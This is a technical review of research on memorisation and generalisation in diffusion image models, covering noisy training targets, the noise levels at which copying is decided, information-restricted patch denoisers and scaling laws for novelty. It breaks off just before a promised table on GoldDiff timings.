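During training, a network receives, for each noisy image, the direction back to the one clean example it came from, which equals the exact score only on average. Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization through variance* that this randomness is a major reason why networks generate new images. If so, networks trained on the exact score should copy training images more, and researchers have since tested this. Related experiments show at which noise levels, and for which inputs, a network must differ from the exact score.

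### A target that is right on average

The target for a noisy input x made from example y is (y − x)/σ². Several examples could have produced the same x, so the target varies. Its variance is the variance of y given x, divided by σ⁴. For the dataset of two one-pixel images, +1 and −1, this is

variance of the target = (1 − tanh²(x/σ²))/σ⁴

At σ = 0.2, the variance is 625 at the midpoint, x = 0, but less than 0.001 at x = 0.3. It is high at the midpoint because the input could have come from either example, and the two possible targets point in opposite directions. Farther away, the input clearly came from the nearer example. Vastola calls places like the midpoint boundary regions. A network should make its largest errors there, which could lead it to generate samples in the gaps between neighbouring training examples.

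The theory describes an average over many training runs. Each run draws its own noisy images and learns a slightly different score. Vastola shows that averaging the generated samples over runs is equivalent to adding noise to the sampling equation, if the errors in the score are roughly Gaussian. If the learned score equals the exact score on average, this added noise is the only reason the samples aren't copies of the training images.

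Vastola calculates the added noise for three models. The simplest has no network. At every sampling step, it picks a training example at random, according to the posterior weights, and uses that example's target to perturb the exact score. The added noise is proportional to the variance of the target. Vastola enlarges the perturbations as the steps get shorter, because otherwise they would average out over many steps.

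Another model is a weighted sum of F fixed features, fitted to P noisy images. As P grows, the added noise persists only if F grows in proportion. If F stays fixed, the model converges to the exact score, provided the features can represent it. The last model, a very wide network whose weights barely change during training, behaves similarly. If parameters count as features, the ratio F/P may not be negligible in practice. One of Karras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks has about 56 million parameters and was trained on 200 million noisy images.

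In experiments with 100 linear models trained on the points −1, 0 and 1, the samples spread further into the gaps when F/P was larger and when sampling stopped at a higher noise level. For four points at the corners of a square, the samples filled either the sides or the diagonals, depending on the features and the square's orientation. Vastola also found that the simplest model can make samples in the gaps less likely, because the added noise drives them out again. Errors that persist across noise levels might keep samples in the gaps, but this is speculation.

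The noisy-target theory does not easily explain why separately trained networks agree. Random errors would differ from run to run, yet Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks generated nearly the same faces after training on disjoint sets. Vastola suggests that sampling averages the errors out. But averaging them out leaves the exact score, and the exact scores of two disjoint datasets lead to different training images.

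### How random the target is for images

The large variance at the midpoint has little effect on training, because few training inputs fall there. In the two-point example, the variance averaged over all noisy training inputs is about 0.45 at σ = 1 and 0.0006 at σ = 0.2.

For images, the randomness disappears at much higher noise levels. Bertrand and colleagues based their case against Vastola on the finding that the exact velocity aligns early with the direction to the source image, which on CIFAR-10 happens before σ falls to 4. Their measure, cosine similarity, somewhat overstates the agreement because both directions contain the same noise. For images with a standard deviation of 0.5, the similarity would be about 0.89 even at the start of generation, when the exact velocity points to the dataset average and contains no information about the source.

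The posterior weights measure this more directly. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the largest weight averages about 0.95 at σ = 2.25. Below that noise level, the random target nearly always equals the exact one. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the remaining randomness is exponentially small in the dimension when the number of examples is comparable to the dimension.

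This seems to contradict the common statement that the target becomes extremely noisy as σ falls. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the target's variance as roughly d/σ² at low noise, where d is the dimension, but only for data that have a density. With such data, many slightly different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, whereas in a finite training set usually only one could have.

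### Training on nearly exact targets

Bertrand and colleagues also retrained networks after removing much of the randomness from the target. They replaced the target's single source image with a weighted average of M training images, chosen at random but always including the source, with weights from the exact formula's softmax over those images. They prove that this target has the same average as the usual one and no more variance. With M = 128, 256 or 1,000, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA did no worse than with the usual target, and their Fréchet inception distances improved slightly as M grew.

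This experiment has two weaknesses. The Fréchet inception distance cannot show that the images stayed equally new. The target also remained partly random, because when a handful of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images share the posterior weight, a subset of 1,000 will usually contain only the source image from that handful.

In *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that avoids both problems. They trained networks on a subset of ImageNet, using the subset's exact score as the target, and counted how many generated images were copies of training images. The networks still generated new images, so novelty does not require a random target. Training was still random in another way, because each step used a random batch. Wu and colleagues also showed that a large learning rate can keep a network away from the exact score.

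The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Vastola's calculations hold for the models they describe, but those examples have one or two dimensions, where the target stays random until late in generation. The calculations don't explain why networks trained on images avoid copying. At low noise, replacing the random target with the exact one changes almost nothing, because both point to the same training image. A network that has not stored that image cannot predict its details from the noisy input, so the details act like noise with either target. This variation comes from the finite sample of images, and averaging the targets doesn't remove it.

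### The noise levels that decide whether a sample is new

Bertrand and colleagues trained the same network on 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its error against the exact velocity on noisy training images. With more images, the error grew mainly around σ = 5.7 and at the very end of generation. Niedoba and colleagues found error in four other networks over a range of noise levels that includes σ = 5.7.

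One experiment tested which stage of sampling makes the images new. It used the exact velocity down to a chosen noise level and the network from there on, with the same 256 starting noises for each choice, and measured the perceptual distance from each result to the nearest training image. When the switch came at σ = 4 or higher, the images were as far from the training images as those the network generated alone. Switching at lower noise levels reduced the distance, and after a switch at σ = 1.5 the final image was nearly identical to the training image that the exact velocity alone would have reached.

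So on CIFAR-10 the sampling path must leave the exact one before σ falls to about 1.5. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that novelty arises early, from the first of the two stages of error. Yet a sampler can follow the exact velocity through σ = 5.7, where the error peaks, and still produce new images, so the departure that produces them comes slightly later than the peak.

Dodson and colleagues instead switched between two trained networks. One was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and never produced copies, while the other was trained on 1,000 and usually did. In each test, one network handled most of the noise levels and the other handled a single range. The table gives the share of 256 samples that were copies.

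| Range given to the other network | Mostly the 1,000-image network | Mostly the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

The network used in the middle range determines whether the samples are copies. This range is wide, but it contains the narrower window from Bertrand and colleagues' experiment.

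A network can copy its training images without resembling the exact denoiser at every noise level. Dodson and colleagues added noise to unseen test images and checked whether a single denoising step returned something close to one training image. Below σ = 0.3, the exact denoiser for the 1,000 training images did so almost every time. The network trained on those images did so most often for σ between about 1.1 and 5.3, but still no more than 26% of the time, and almost never at very low noise. Its samples are still copies because the sampling path has already reached a noisy training image by the time the noise is low.

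### Inputs that training almost never visits

At low noise, the network can depart from the exact denoiser on noisy versions of unseen images because training hardly covers such inputs. At noise level σ, nearly all noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 training image lie in a thin shell around it of radius σ√3072, or about 55σ. If an unseen image is a distance r from the training image, its noisy version lies about √(r² + 3072σ²) from the training image, slightly outside the shell.

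Dodson and colleagues define each shell so that it contains nearly 99% of the noisy versions of its training image. A noisy unseen image falls inside a shell of that thickness only if the original unseen image is less than roughly 16σ from the training image. Two typical CIFAR-10 images are about 39 apart, so their noisy versions share a shell only when σ is above about 2.4. The nearest training image is closer than that, so the overlap extends to somewhat lower noise. At σ = 0.1, only near-duplicates are close enough to share a shell.

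Coverage is the share of noisy unseen images that fall inside at least one shell. Below about σ = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 shells do not overlap. Dodson and colleagues prove that if training inputs come only from such separate shells, infinitely many denoisers minimise the loss. These denoisers all return the right training image inside each shell, but they can return anything elsewhere.

Song and colleagues show that sampling mostly happens outside the shells. They used a large diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet and divided the distance from the current sample to a training image by the shell's radius. For noisy training images, the ratio for the best-matching shell stays very close to 1, but during sampling it rises above 1 within a few steps.

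Song and colleagues then compared four sizes of this transformer with the exact score. Larger models were closer to it on noisy training images but further from it on the inputs they received during sampling. When the largest model started from a noisy training image at any point in the last 80% of the sampling schedule, it returned the original image. A network can thus reproduce its training images from noisy versions of them and still generate new images from pure noise. They call this selective underfitting.

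Class labels provide further evidence that a network's behaviour inside the shells does not determine its behaviour outside them. On noisy training images, the exact score for one class and the exact score for the whole dataset are almost equal at most noise levels, because both point to the same image. But the learned versions of these two scores differ clearly during sampling.

To test whether this freedom matters, Song and colleagues removed part of it. They kept the exact score of their small ImageNet subset as the target but drew the noisy inputs from increasingly large sets of images. As the input set grew, the networks began to copy the small subset, whatever their architecture. This confirms that copying requires training on inputs near images outside the subset. The result is less surprising than it sounds, though, because the wider training explicitly trains the network to turn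 noisy versions of those images into images from the subset.

### Skipping the most dangerous noise levels

As the noise decreases, coverage falls and the largest posterior weight rises. Dodson and colleagues expect the greatest risk of copying at noise levels where both are fairly high. At those levels, the exact denoiser's output is already close to a single training image, and the training inputs still cover the places where noisy unseen images lie. At higher noise the target is an average over many images, and at lower noise the network learns the target only inside the shells.

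They tested this by leaving the dangerous noise levels out of training. With ordinary training on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, 78.8% of generated images were copies and the Fréchet inception distance was 3.72. Skipping all noise levels between σ = 1 and σ = 5 reduced copies to 0.7% and improved the distance to 2.35. The network still had to denoise at those levels during sampling, using what it had learned at the levels on either side. On 1,024 small CelebA faces, skipping a similar middle range reduced copies from 75% to 9%, although there was a trade-off between image quality and reduced copying across the ranges they tried.

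### The gap between training and unseen images

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured how much larger the denoising error is on unseen images than on training images, as a fraction of the training error. In strong ImageNet and CIFAR networks that do not copy outright, this gap was largest in the same range, at intermediate noise, and dropped sharply on both sides. It grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. Eventually the error on unseen images began to rise while the training error kept falling.

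They explain the shape of the gap with a two-dimensional model. Training points and validation points alternate around a circle, and the denoiser is the exact one for training points blurred by Gaussian noise of standard deviation δ:

D(x, σ) = (δ²x + σ²·D*(x, s))/s², with s² = σ² + δ²

D* is the exact denoiser of the unblurred points. When σ is large, D returns roughly the centre of the circle for every input, so the error is the same for training and validation points. When σ is much smaller than δ, D returns its input almost unchanged, and the errors are again equal. D pulls inputs towards training points only at intermediate σ, which lowers the error on training points and raises it on validation points. A larger δ or a denser circle reduces the gap between the two errors.

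The model reproduces the shape of the measured curves but explains novelty poorly. Its samples are training points with noise of size δ added in every direction, including off the circle, whereas a trained image network produces much better samples.

Kaiser and Kollmann also took the images a network predicts partway through sampling and compared each with its 20 nearest training images and 20 nearest validation images of the same class, using the features of a separate vision network. On ImageNet, the predictions were closer to the training images, and this gap grew with longer training and larger models. Similarity to the validation images did not fall, so the samples were not getting worse. A network's predictions can therefore become more similar to its training data without the network producing anything that a test for copies would detect.

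At low noise, predictions made during sampling were also less similar to both sets than predictions made from noisy validation images. So the states reached during sampling differ from noisy unseen images, and tests on such images, including Dodson and colleagues' coverage, only approximate how a network behaves during sampling.

### Which departures novelty requires

A network can match the exact score at high noise and still produce new images. On CIFAR-10, a sampler can do so when it follows the exact score down to about σ = 4.

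At noise levels between about σ = 4 and σ = 1.5, the network has to depart from the exact score, even on noisy training images, because many noisy unseen images lie in the training images' shells. A network that pulled every input in those shells all the way to a single training image would do the same to the unseen images.

At low noise, whether the network needs to depart from the exact score depends on the input. It can match the exact score on noisy training images as closely as its capacity allows, so any error there is harmless but unnecessary. On a nearly finished new image, it must depart from the exact score to avoid copying a training image, but this adds almost nothing to the training loss.

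A network that is free to depart from the exact score does not necessarily generate good samples. In the very wide networks that Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analyse, long training can minimise the loss through narrow corrections around the training examples. Everywhere else, the network's output is what it would be if the input were pure noise, and the covariance learned earlier in training is lost. The resulting samples are neither copies of training examples nor faithful to the data. Song and colleagues found that, among networks that fit the exact score equally well on training inputs, those with more convolution generated better images. A network's behaviour outside the shells therefore depends heavily on its architecture.

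## How much information a denoiser can use before it copies

The exact denoiser copies because a whole noisy image usually contains enough information to identify one training example long before the image is clean. The example is harder to identify if the denoiser uses only part of the image. In July 2026, Hunt and colleagues developed this idea into a general theory, with a formula for how much information each output pixel can use before its value comes from a single training image.

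### A restricted view for each pixel

They call their models Bayesian information-restricted diffusion (BIRD) models. Each output pixel p has a view v(p), which is some part or summary of the noisy image x. The model returns the best estimate of the pixel given that view:

D(x, σ)[p] = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) · yᵢ[p], with wᵢ(p) = P(v(p) | yᵢ) / Σⱼ P(v(p) | yⱼ)

The weight wᵢ(p) is the posterior probability that training example yᵢ was the source of the noisy image, given only the view. The view can vary by pixel and noise level, and can include randomness. The formula gives the exact denoiser when every view is the whole image, and a local score machine when each view is a patch around the pixel. It also covers the equivariant version, where the view hides how far the image has been shifted.

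### When a view identifies the training example

Two quantities from information theory describe how much a view reveals. The posterior entropy measures how widely the weights are spread:

S = −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ

The entropy S of the weights is zero when one example has all the weight and ln N when all N examples have equal weight. For 50,000 examples, the maximum is about 10.8 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). One can think of exp(S) as the number of examples that are still plausible.

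The mutual information I is the average amount by which the view reduces uncertainty about the clean image. It refers to images from the population, so it depends on the view and the noise level but not on the training set. The main result of Hunt and colleagues connects the two quantities:

S = ln N − I if I < ln N, and S = 0 otherwise

Each nat of information divides the number of plausible examples by about 2.7. With 50,000 examples, a view carrying 5 nats leaves about 340 of them, and 10.8 nats or more are enough to leave only one.

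Below this boundary, the estimate averages over many examples and comes close to the population average, so two separate training sets give nearly the same output. Hunt and colleagues call this the generalising phase. The name implies more than the theorem proves, because a denoiser that ignored its input and always returned the average image would also qualify. Above the boundary, a pixel takes its value from one training image, which they call memorisation. Different pixels can still take their values from different images, so a local model above the boundary may produce a patch mosaic instead of a copy of a whole image.

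Part of the proof uses Fano's inequality, which implies that a receiver can't reliably identify one of N equally likely messages from fewer than ln N nats of information. Copying therefore requires at least ln N nats. To show that more than ln N nats forces copying, Hunt and colleagues use the random energy model, as Biroli and colleagues did for whole images.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the population and that the log-probabilities of the view under different examples do not have heavy tails. The information must also vary little from one noisy image to the next. Even then, the result is exact only in the limit of large ln N. The correction is of order ln ln N / ln N, which is 0.22 for 50,000 examples, so on real datasets the change should be gradual. The theorem covers only noisy versions of real images. The proof does not extend to partly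 generated images, because they already depend on the training set.

### The critical patch size

Suppose the images are greyscale and their pixels are independent with variance 1. A noisy pixel then carries at most ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) nats about its clean value, and a patch L pixels wide carries at most

I = (L²/2) · ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Setting this equal to ln N gives the critical width:

L_c = √(2 ln N / ln(1 + 1/σ²))

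| Noise level σ | Nats per pixel | Critical width, 50,000 images | Critical width, 50 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

At σ = 1, a 5 × 5 patch carries 8.7 nats of information and leaves about nine of the 50,000 images plausible. A 7 × 7 patch carries 17 nats, far more than needed to single out one image. Making the dataset a thousand times larger widens the critical patch by only 28%, because its width grows as the square root of the logarithm of the dataset size. If the patch covers the whole image, the formula gives the same collapse threshold as the earlier comparison of volumes.

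Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so they partly repeat each other's information. If the clean patch has variances λₖ along its principal components, the information is at most

I ≤ ½ Σₖ ln(1 + λₖ/σ²)

For two pixels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the component variances are 1.9 and 0.1. At σ = 0.3 the pair carries at most 1.9 nats, compared with 2.5 for independent pixels. In the extreme case where every patch is a single shade, the critical patch at σ = 1 would be about 50,000 pixels wide. Gaussian data reach the bound, and any other data with the same covariance carry less information. The widths in the table are therefore lower limits for greyscale photographs with unit variance.

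The best patch size for denoising should be close to the largest size at which many training patches remain plausible. Up to that size, widening the patch helps because it gives the formula more evidence about the clean pixel. Beyond it, the formula only copies from the nearest training patch, which generally doesn't match a new image exactly. Hunt and colleagues show this with one training image and one unseen image at σ = 1. With 5 × 5 patches, the results were equally poor for both images. The unseen image was restored best with 7 × 7 patches. With patches 15 or more pixels wide, the formula restored the training image perfectly but failed on the unseen one.

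The critical width always shrinks as the noise falls, because each pixel then carries more information. This gives a reason for the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli measured in their networks, but it does not explain how networks learn to use them.

### Why larger images may need little extra data

A patch also has to be wide enough to denoise well, especially when the noise is strong. Hunt and colleagues estimate the necessary width from the power spectrum, which gives the variance of the images at each spatial frequency k. In photographs the spectrum falls roughly as 1/k^α, with α between about 1.7 and 1.9. If α were exactly 2, the images would be scale-invariant, meaning their statistics would be the same after zooming in or out.

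The necessary width is roughly the scale at which the noise and the image have equal power:

L_spec = (σ²/A)^(1/α)

This is also the approximate radius of the Wiener filter. For α = 2, it grows in proportion to σ. At high noise, the critical width L_c also grows in proportion to σ, because ln(1 + 1/σ²) is close to 1/σ² and L_c is therefore close to σ√(2 ln N). A dataset large enough to allow the necessary width at one high noise level is therefore large enough at all higher levels. Larger images have broader patterns that remain visible at higher noise, but denoising those patterns requires no additional training images.

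Real photographs have α slightly below 2, so the necessary width grows a little faster than the critical one. For the critical width to grow as fast, ln N must grow in proportion to W^ε, where W is the width of the image and ε = 2 − α. Suppose 50,000 images are just enough for photographs 32 pixels wide. Photographs 1,024 pixels wide would then need about 4.4 million images if ε = 0.1 and about 20 trillion if ε = 0.3. Only the first number is practical, though both are tiny compared with the roughly 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ images the exact denoiser would need if all pixels were independent.

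The actual constants depend on the data, and Hunt and colleagues saw little sign that the requirement grows in their experiments on small images. The calculation also covers only the width a denoiser needs to exploit the covariance, so a patch that wide can still be too small to produce a coherent picture.

### Measuring the boundary

The posterior entropy S is easy to compute for a finite training set, so Hunt and colleagues could test the formula. They took 5 × 5 patches from images 32 pixels wide, varied the noise variance from 0.001 to about 32, and used training sets of 256 to 16,384 images. For each combination they plotted ln N − S, which should equal the mutual information until the mutual information reaches ln N, and then stay at ln N.

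For artificial Gaussian images, whose mutual information is known exactly, the curves followed the prediction and levelled off at ln N. For images from a mixture of 16 Gaussian clusters, the entropy levelled off twice, first when the patch was enough to identify the cluster (speciation) and later the example (copying), so the same mathematics describes both.

The test on photographs is less direct because nobody can calculate their true mutual information, so Hunt and colleagues used the Gaussian upper bound. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the measured curves stayed at or below this bound, and mostly close to it. In a separate comparison on greyscale CelebA, greyscale CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the critical width and the necessary width rose similarly with the noise level.

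### Attention networks early in training

Kamb and Ganguli's local formulas predicted the outputs of small convolutional networks well but were less accurate for a UNet with self-attention. Hunt and colleagues found that similar formulas predict the outputs of attention-based networks early in training. They trained diffusion transformers and UNets with self-attention on separate subsets of 10,000 images, then compared each network's outputs with the formula's for the same subset and starting noise.

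They also chose the patch sizes without using the networks. They set aside about 2,000 training images, built the formula from the rest, and at each noise level selected the patch size with which the formula best denoised the held-out images. For three of the datasets, the patches consisted of the input pixels with the largest Wiener filter weights. On CIFAR-10 they used square patches, but they chose the equivariant formula there because it matched the networks better.

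The table gives the median r² after 30 and 400 passes through the data (epochs).

| Dataset | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | UNet, 30 epochs | UNet, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Agreement between the formula's images and the networks' images peaked after roughly 10 to 30 epochs and then slowly fell. At the peak, the UNets and transformers generated nearly identical images from the same noise, whichever subset they had learned from, and the formula's images closely resembled them. This supports the idea that networks with different architectures first learn similar local calculations.

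At ordinary learning rates, the overall colours of the images swing back and forth early in training, so Hunt and colleagues averaged the networks' weights over the last five epochs. They also trained the networks to predict a mixture of the image and the noise, which made the outputs steadier.

Agreement falls later in training, which shows that the local formula describes a stage of training rather than the finished network. Early images looked like patch mosaics. After 300 epochs, the parts of the transformer's images fitted together across the whole picture, and transformers trained on separate subsets still produced similar images. So the networks had learned long-range structure common to both subsets, and the fall was not simply the start of copying. The table probably understates the change, because r² compares pixel values and Hunt and colleagues found the difference more obvious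 in the images than in the numbers.

Kamb and Ganguli argue in *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models* that excessive locality causes garbled text and malformed fingers. If so, these mistakes should become less common as a network moves beyond the local stage.

If a network uses distant pixels without copying, the theory does not explain why it doesn't copy. The boundary applies only to denoisers that make the best possible use of their view to identify a training image, so it does not apply to the Wiener filter, which uses every pixel of the noisy image and never copies. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other biases from architecture or learning, such as a preference for linear functions. They did not measure how much information the trained networks use. They infer that the networks operate near the boundary because the networks'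 images resemble those of a formula that does.

### How much a sample reveals about its training set

One can also measure the transition in trained networks without assuming anything about their views. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) defines model information as the mutual information between a generated sample and the model that produced it. Suppose many models each learn from a different random training set. If they copy their training data, one sample is enough to identify its model, but if they all generate the same distribution, a sample carries no information about which model produced it.

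Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate for images, but here it reduces to a comparison of denoisers. In this report's notation, the formula is

model information = ∫ E‖D_m(x, σ) − D̄(x, σ)‖² / σ³ dσ

D_m is the denoiser of one model, x is a noisy sample from that model, and D̄ is the denoiser for the combined output of all the models. Pai and colleagues trained four models for each setting, using two to estimate D̄ and two to measure the difference between D_m and D̄. On FashionMNIST, using up to ten models gave almost the same values. They stopped the integral at about σ = 0.006 because model information becomes infinite when models copy exactly.

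Low model information does not guarantee good images. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model and the population equals the model information plus the divergence between the models' combined output and the population. This second term reflects any mistakes the models share.

Pai and colleagues derived a scaling law from a simple case in which the model learns only the covariance of N Gaussian examples in d dimensions. With fewer than d examples, the estimated covariance is zero in d − N directions. Which directions these are depends on the training set, so samples reveal a great deal about it. With many more than d examples, the errors in the covariance shrink as 1/√N. Model information depends on the square of these errors, and it falls as

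d²/(4N)

In this simple case the transition is sharp, at N = d. In real networks it extends over more than a tenfold range of dataset sizes. Pai and colleagues therefore treat the data as many independent groups with different dimensions d, so that each group has its transition at a different N:

model information ≈ F(P) + k · P^(−b) · (average over groups of d · h(N/d))

P is the number of parameters relative to a reference size, and h is the model information per dimension in the simple case. The typical group size, called the critical training-set size N_c, grows as a power of P. The term F(P) accounts for errors in the estimate and for differences between training runs on the same data. The law has nine fitted parameters.

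They fitted it to UNets with 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, trained on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. N_c rose only 2.4-fold, from about 350 images for the smallest network to about 840 for the largest, which had twelve times as many parameters. About half of the generated images were copies when N, the number of training photographs, was near N_c/4, and none were when N was just above N_c.

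Images generated with training sets just larger than N_c were new but blurred, and the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) had a local peak there. The distance then fell as the dataset grew, so good fidelity required much more data than novelty did.

When Pai and colleagues fitted the law to only the three smaller networks, it also accurately predicted the results of training the largest on 250,000 images. The measured model information was within 7% of the prediction, and the Fréchet inception distance was within 15%. As predicted, none of the generated images were copies.

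The critical sizes probably depend on training time as well as network size. Pai and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on every dataset with fewer than about 6,500 images, and all the critical sizes fall in this range. Copying starts later on larger datasets, so the same networks might copy considerably larger datasets if they trained for ten times as many steps, which would raise N_c.

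## How well analytic denoisers predict larger and different models

The formulas most closely match small convolutional networks and attention-based networks early in training. Most image generators in use contain attention and train for much longer on far more images. Several groups have tested the formulas under some of these harder conditions.

### Finished networks with attention

Kamb and Ganguli compared images from a publicly available UNet with self-attention, pretrained on CIFAR-10, with those from their equivariant local formula, which they left unchanged. Over 100 starting noises, the median r² with the UNet's images was 0.77 for the formula and 0.48 for the exact denoiser. For their own CIFAR-10 UNet, which had no attention, the medians were 0.90 and 0.41. The formula's lead over the exact denoiser was thus smaller for the UNet with attention (0.29 rather than 0.49), although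 the two UNets may have differed in more than attention.

Looking through the pairs of images, Kamb and Ganguli found three kinds of result:

- In the largest group, the network's image shows a recognisable object and also strongly resembles the formula's less coherent image. The network often keeps part of the patch mosaic as a foreground object and smooths the rest into a background.
- In some pairs the network's own image is incoherent, and the formula predicts it closely.
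- In others the network's image is coherent and its pixel values correlate with the formula's, but the two pictures look little alike.

Kamb and Ganguli describe attention as carving objects out of the mosaic. This describes the finished images, and they leave a quantitative theory of attention to future work.

Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models*, took a first step towards one by adding a single attention layer to the end of a convolutional network. Let g(p) be the list of numbers that the convolutional part computes from the patch around pixel p. The complete network returns

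g(p) + Σ_q α(p, q) · g(q), with α(p, q) ∝ exp(g(p) · g(q))

The sum runs over all positions q in the image and gives the most weight to those whose results resemble g(p). This version leaves out the learned matrices that determine resemblance in an ordinary attention layer.

Finn and colleagues then derived the condition that the best g must satisfy. One part makes g(p) fit the score at p, as in the purely local theory, and the other makes g(p) useful to the distant positions that give weight to p. Because g also determines the weights α, the condition does not give g directly from the training images. Unlike the local formulas, it therefore can't yet be used to predict individual pictures.

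They tested the idea on artificial images made of colour pairs. Each image has four "key" colours, drawn at random from red, green, blue and yellow, and each key has a "value" colour. A rule chosen separately for each image assigns a different value to each key colour, so if red goes with blue in one pair, it must go with blue throughout the image. If a model chose the four values independently, only about 8% of its images would obey any such rule. Three models with different forms of attention produced more consistent images than a model with convolution alone. All four models were very small, with two convolutional layers, so the experiment shows that attention can coordinate distant patches, but not how much it does so in a network trained on photographs.

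Attention can also select different pixels for each noisy image, whereas the patch formulas use a selection fixed in advance. Kang and colleagues tested image-dependent selection inside trained transformers, but they did not build a formula that selects pixels this way and compare its images with a network's.

### One family of formulas

In their 2026 paper, Niedoba and colleagues show that the patch formulas are all special cases of one design, which they call a filtered posterior mean collection. Its basic component is a weighted average of training images, with

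wᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ aⱼ (xⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²/2σ²)

where j runs over the pixels and aⱼ sets how much pixel j counts in the comparison. A collection contains many such averages, each with its own weights aⱼ, and a second set of weights determines how they combine into the output image. The designer also chooses which images to average over.

| Formula | Pixels compared | Pixels each average helps fill in | Images averaged |
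|---|---|---|---|
| Exact denoiser | All | All | Training images |
| Local score machine | Square patch | Central pixel | Training images |
| Equivariant local score machine | Square patch | Central pixel | Shifted training images |
| PSPC-Flex | Pixels with most influence on a network's output | The same pixels | Training images |
| Masks from the Wiener filter | Pixels with large filter weights | One pixel | Training images |

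In all of these, a pixel either counts fully or not at all. Niedoba and colleagues allowed any weight of zero or more and adjusted the weights to match the outputs of DDPM++, one of the trained UNets from their earlier work. During fitting, they left each noisy image's source out of the average, because very large weights could otherwise have singled it out. Adjusting either set of weights reduced the error of all three formulas they tried, and adjusting the comparison weights helped most at intermediate noise.

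When fitting started from the Wiener masks, the comparison weights regained the smooth, gradually fading shape of the Wiener filter's rows. This is consistent with Lukoianov and colleagues' proof that the sizes of nonzero filter weights do not matter, because that proof concerns rescaling a pixel together with its noise. In the new formula, a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling a pixel's noise variance, which reduces the pixel's influence on the posterior weights.

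They also enlarged the set of images to average over, adding between 10,000 and 1,000,000 images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. At low noise, shifted, rotated, rescaled and mirrored copies all helped. At higher noise, only left-right mirror images and new images generated by a diffusion model helped consistently. This is probably because patches are small at low noise, and a small piece of an upside-down photograph can still be a plausible texture, while the patches at high noise are large enough to show that something is upside down.

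The table gives r² against images from NCSN++, another trained UNet, for the same 1,000 starting noises. The fitted version is PSPC-Flex with both sets of weights adjusted and generated images added.

| Denoiser | CIFAR-10 | FFHQ | AFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact denoiser | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Local score machine | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Masks from the Wiener filter | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
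| PSPC-Flex | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| PSPC-Flex, fitted | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| DDPM++ network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

On CIFAR-10, fitting closes about a third of the gap between PSPC-Flex and the second network. On FFHQ faces, it makes almost no difference, and the mean squared error rises from 0.045 to 0.046. On AFHQ animals, the plain Wiener filter still has the highest r² of any formula. Niedoba and colleagues report that the fitted formula's images look very similar to those of the original formula, with the same fine artefacts and lack of overall coherence.

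### Fitting a formula to a network

The fitted formula is a different kind of result from the original local theory. Kamb and Ganguli took about twenty patch widths from each network and computed the rest from the training data. On CIFAR-10, the fitted version of PSPC-Flex has one average for each of 1,024 pixels, and each average has 3,072 comparison weights and 3,072 combination weights. The total is about 6.3 million adjustable numbers at each noise level. Over nine noise levels, it already exceeds the 56 million parameters of one of Karras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The formula also averages over images generated by a trained network.

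Such a formula describes the network it was fitted to and no longer predicts from first principles what a network will learn. Testing it on NCSN++ instead of DDPM++ does little to change this, because the two networks' images agree with an r² of 0.93. A real prediction requires setting every quantity before looking at the network's outputs. Hunt and colleagues came closer to this by choosing patch sizes according to how well the formula denoised held-out photographs.

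Fitting still helps find the limits of a type of formula. Even with millions of adjustable weights, a fixed set of weighted averages reached only 0.76 on CIFAR-10. Choosing better patches therefore won't be enough to match these networks, unless the fitting procedure missed a much better solution. Niedoba and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on the input image, or comparing pixels jointly instead of one at a time.

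### A million training images

The formulas are slow to evaluate because each denoising step compares the noisy image with the whole training set. *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by using only part of the training set at each step. Its method, GoldDiff, first compares shrunken versions of the noisy image and all the training images, which takes little compute, and keeps the closest matches. It then measures full-size distances within this group, keeps a smaller set, and evaluates an existing formula over that set.

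The size of each group depends on the noise level. When the noise is strong, the formula needs a large sample, but which images are in it hardly matters, so GoldDiff uses a tenth of the training set. When the noise is weak, missing the closest image would cause a large error, so GoldDiff searches more widely. It keeps a quarter of the training set after the first comparison but averages over only a twentieth.

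Shang and colleagues applied this mainly to the formula with Wiener masks. The table gives the time per denoising step and the r² after ten steps, averaged over 128 images.

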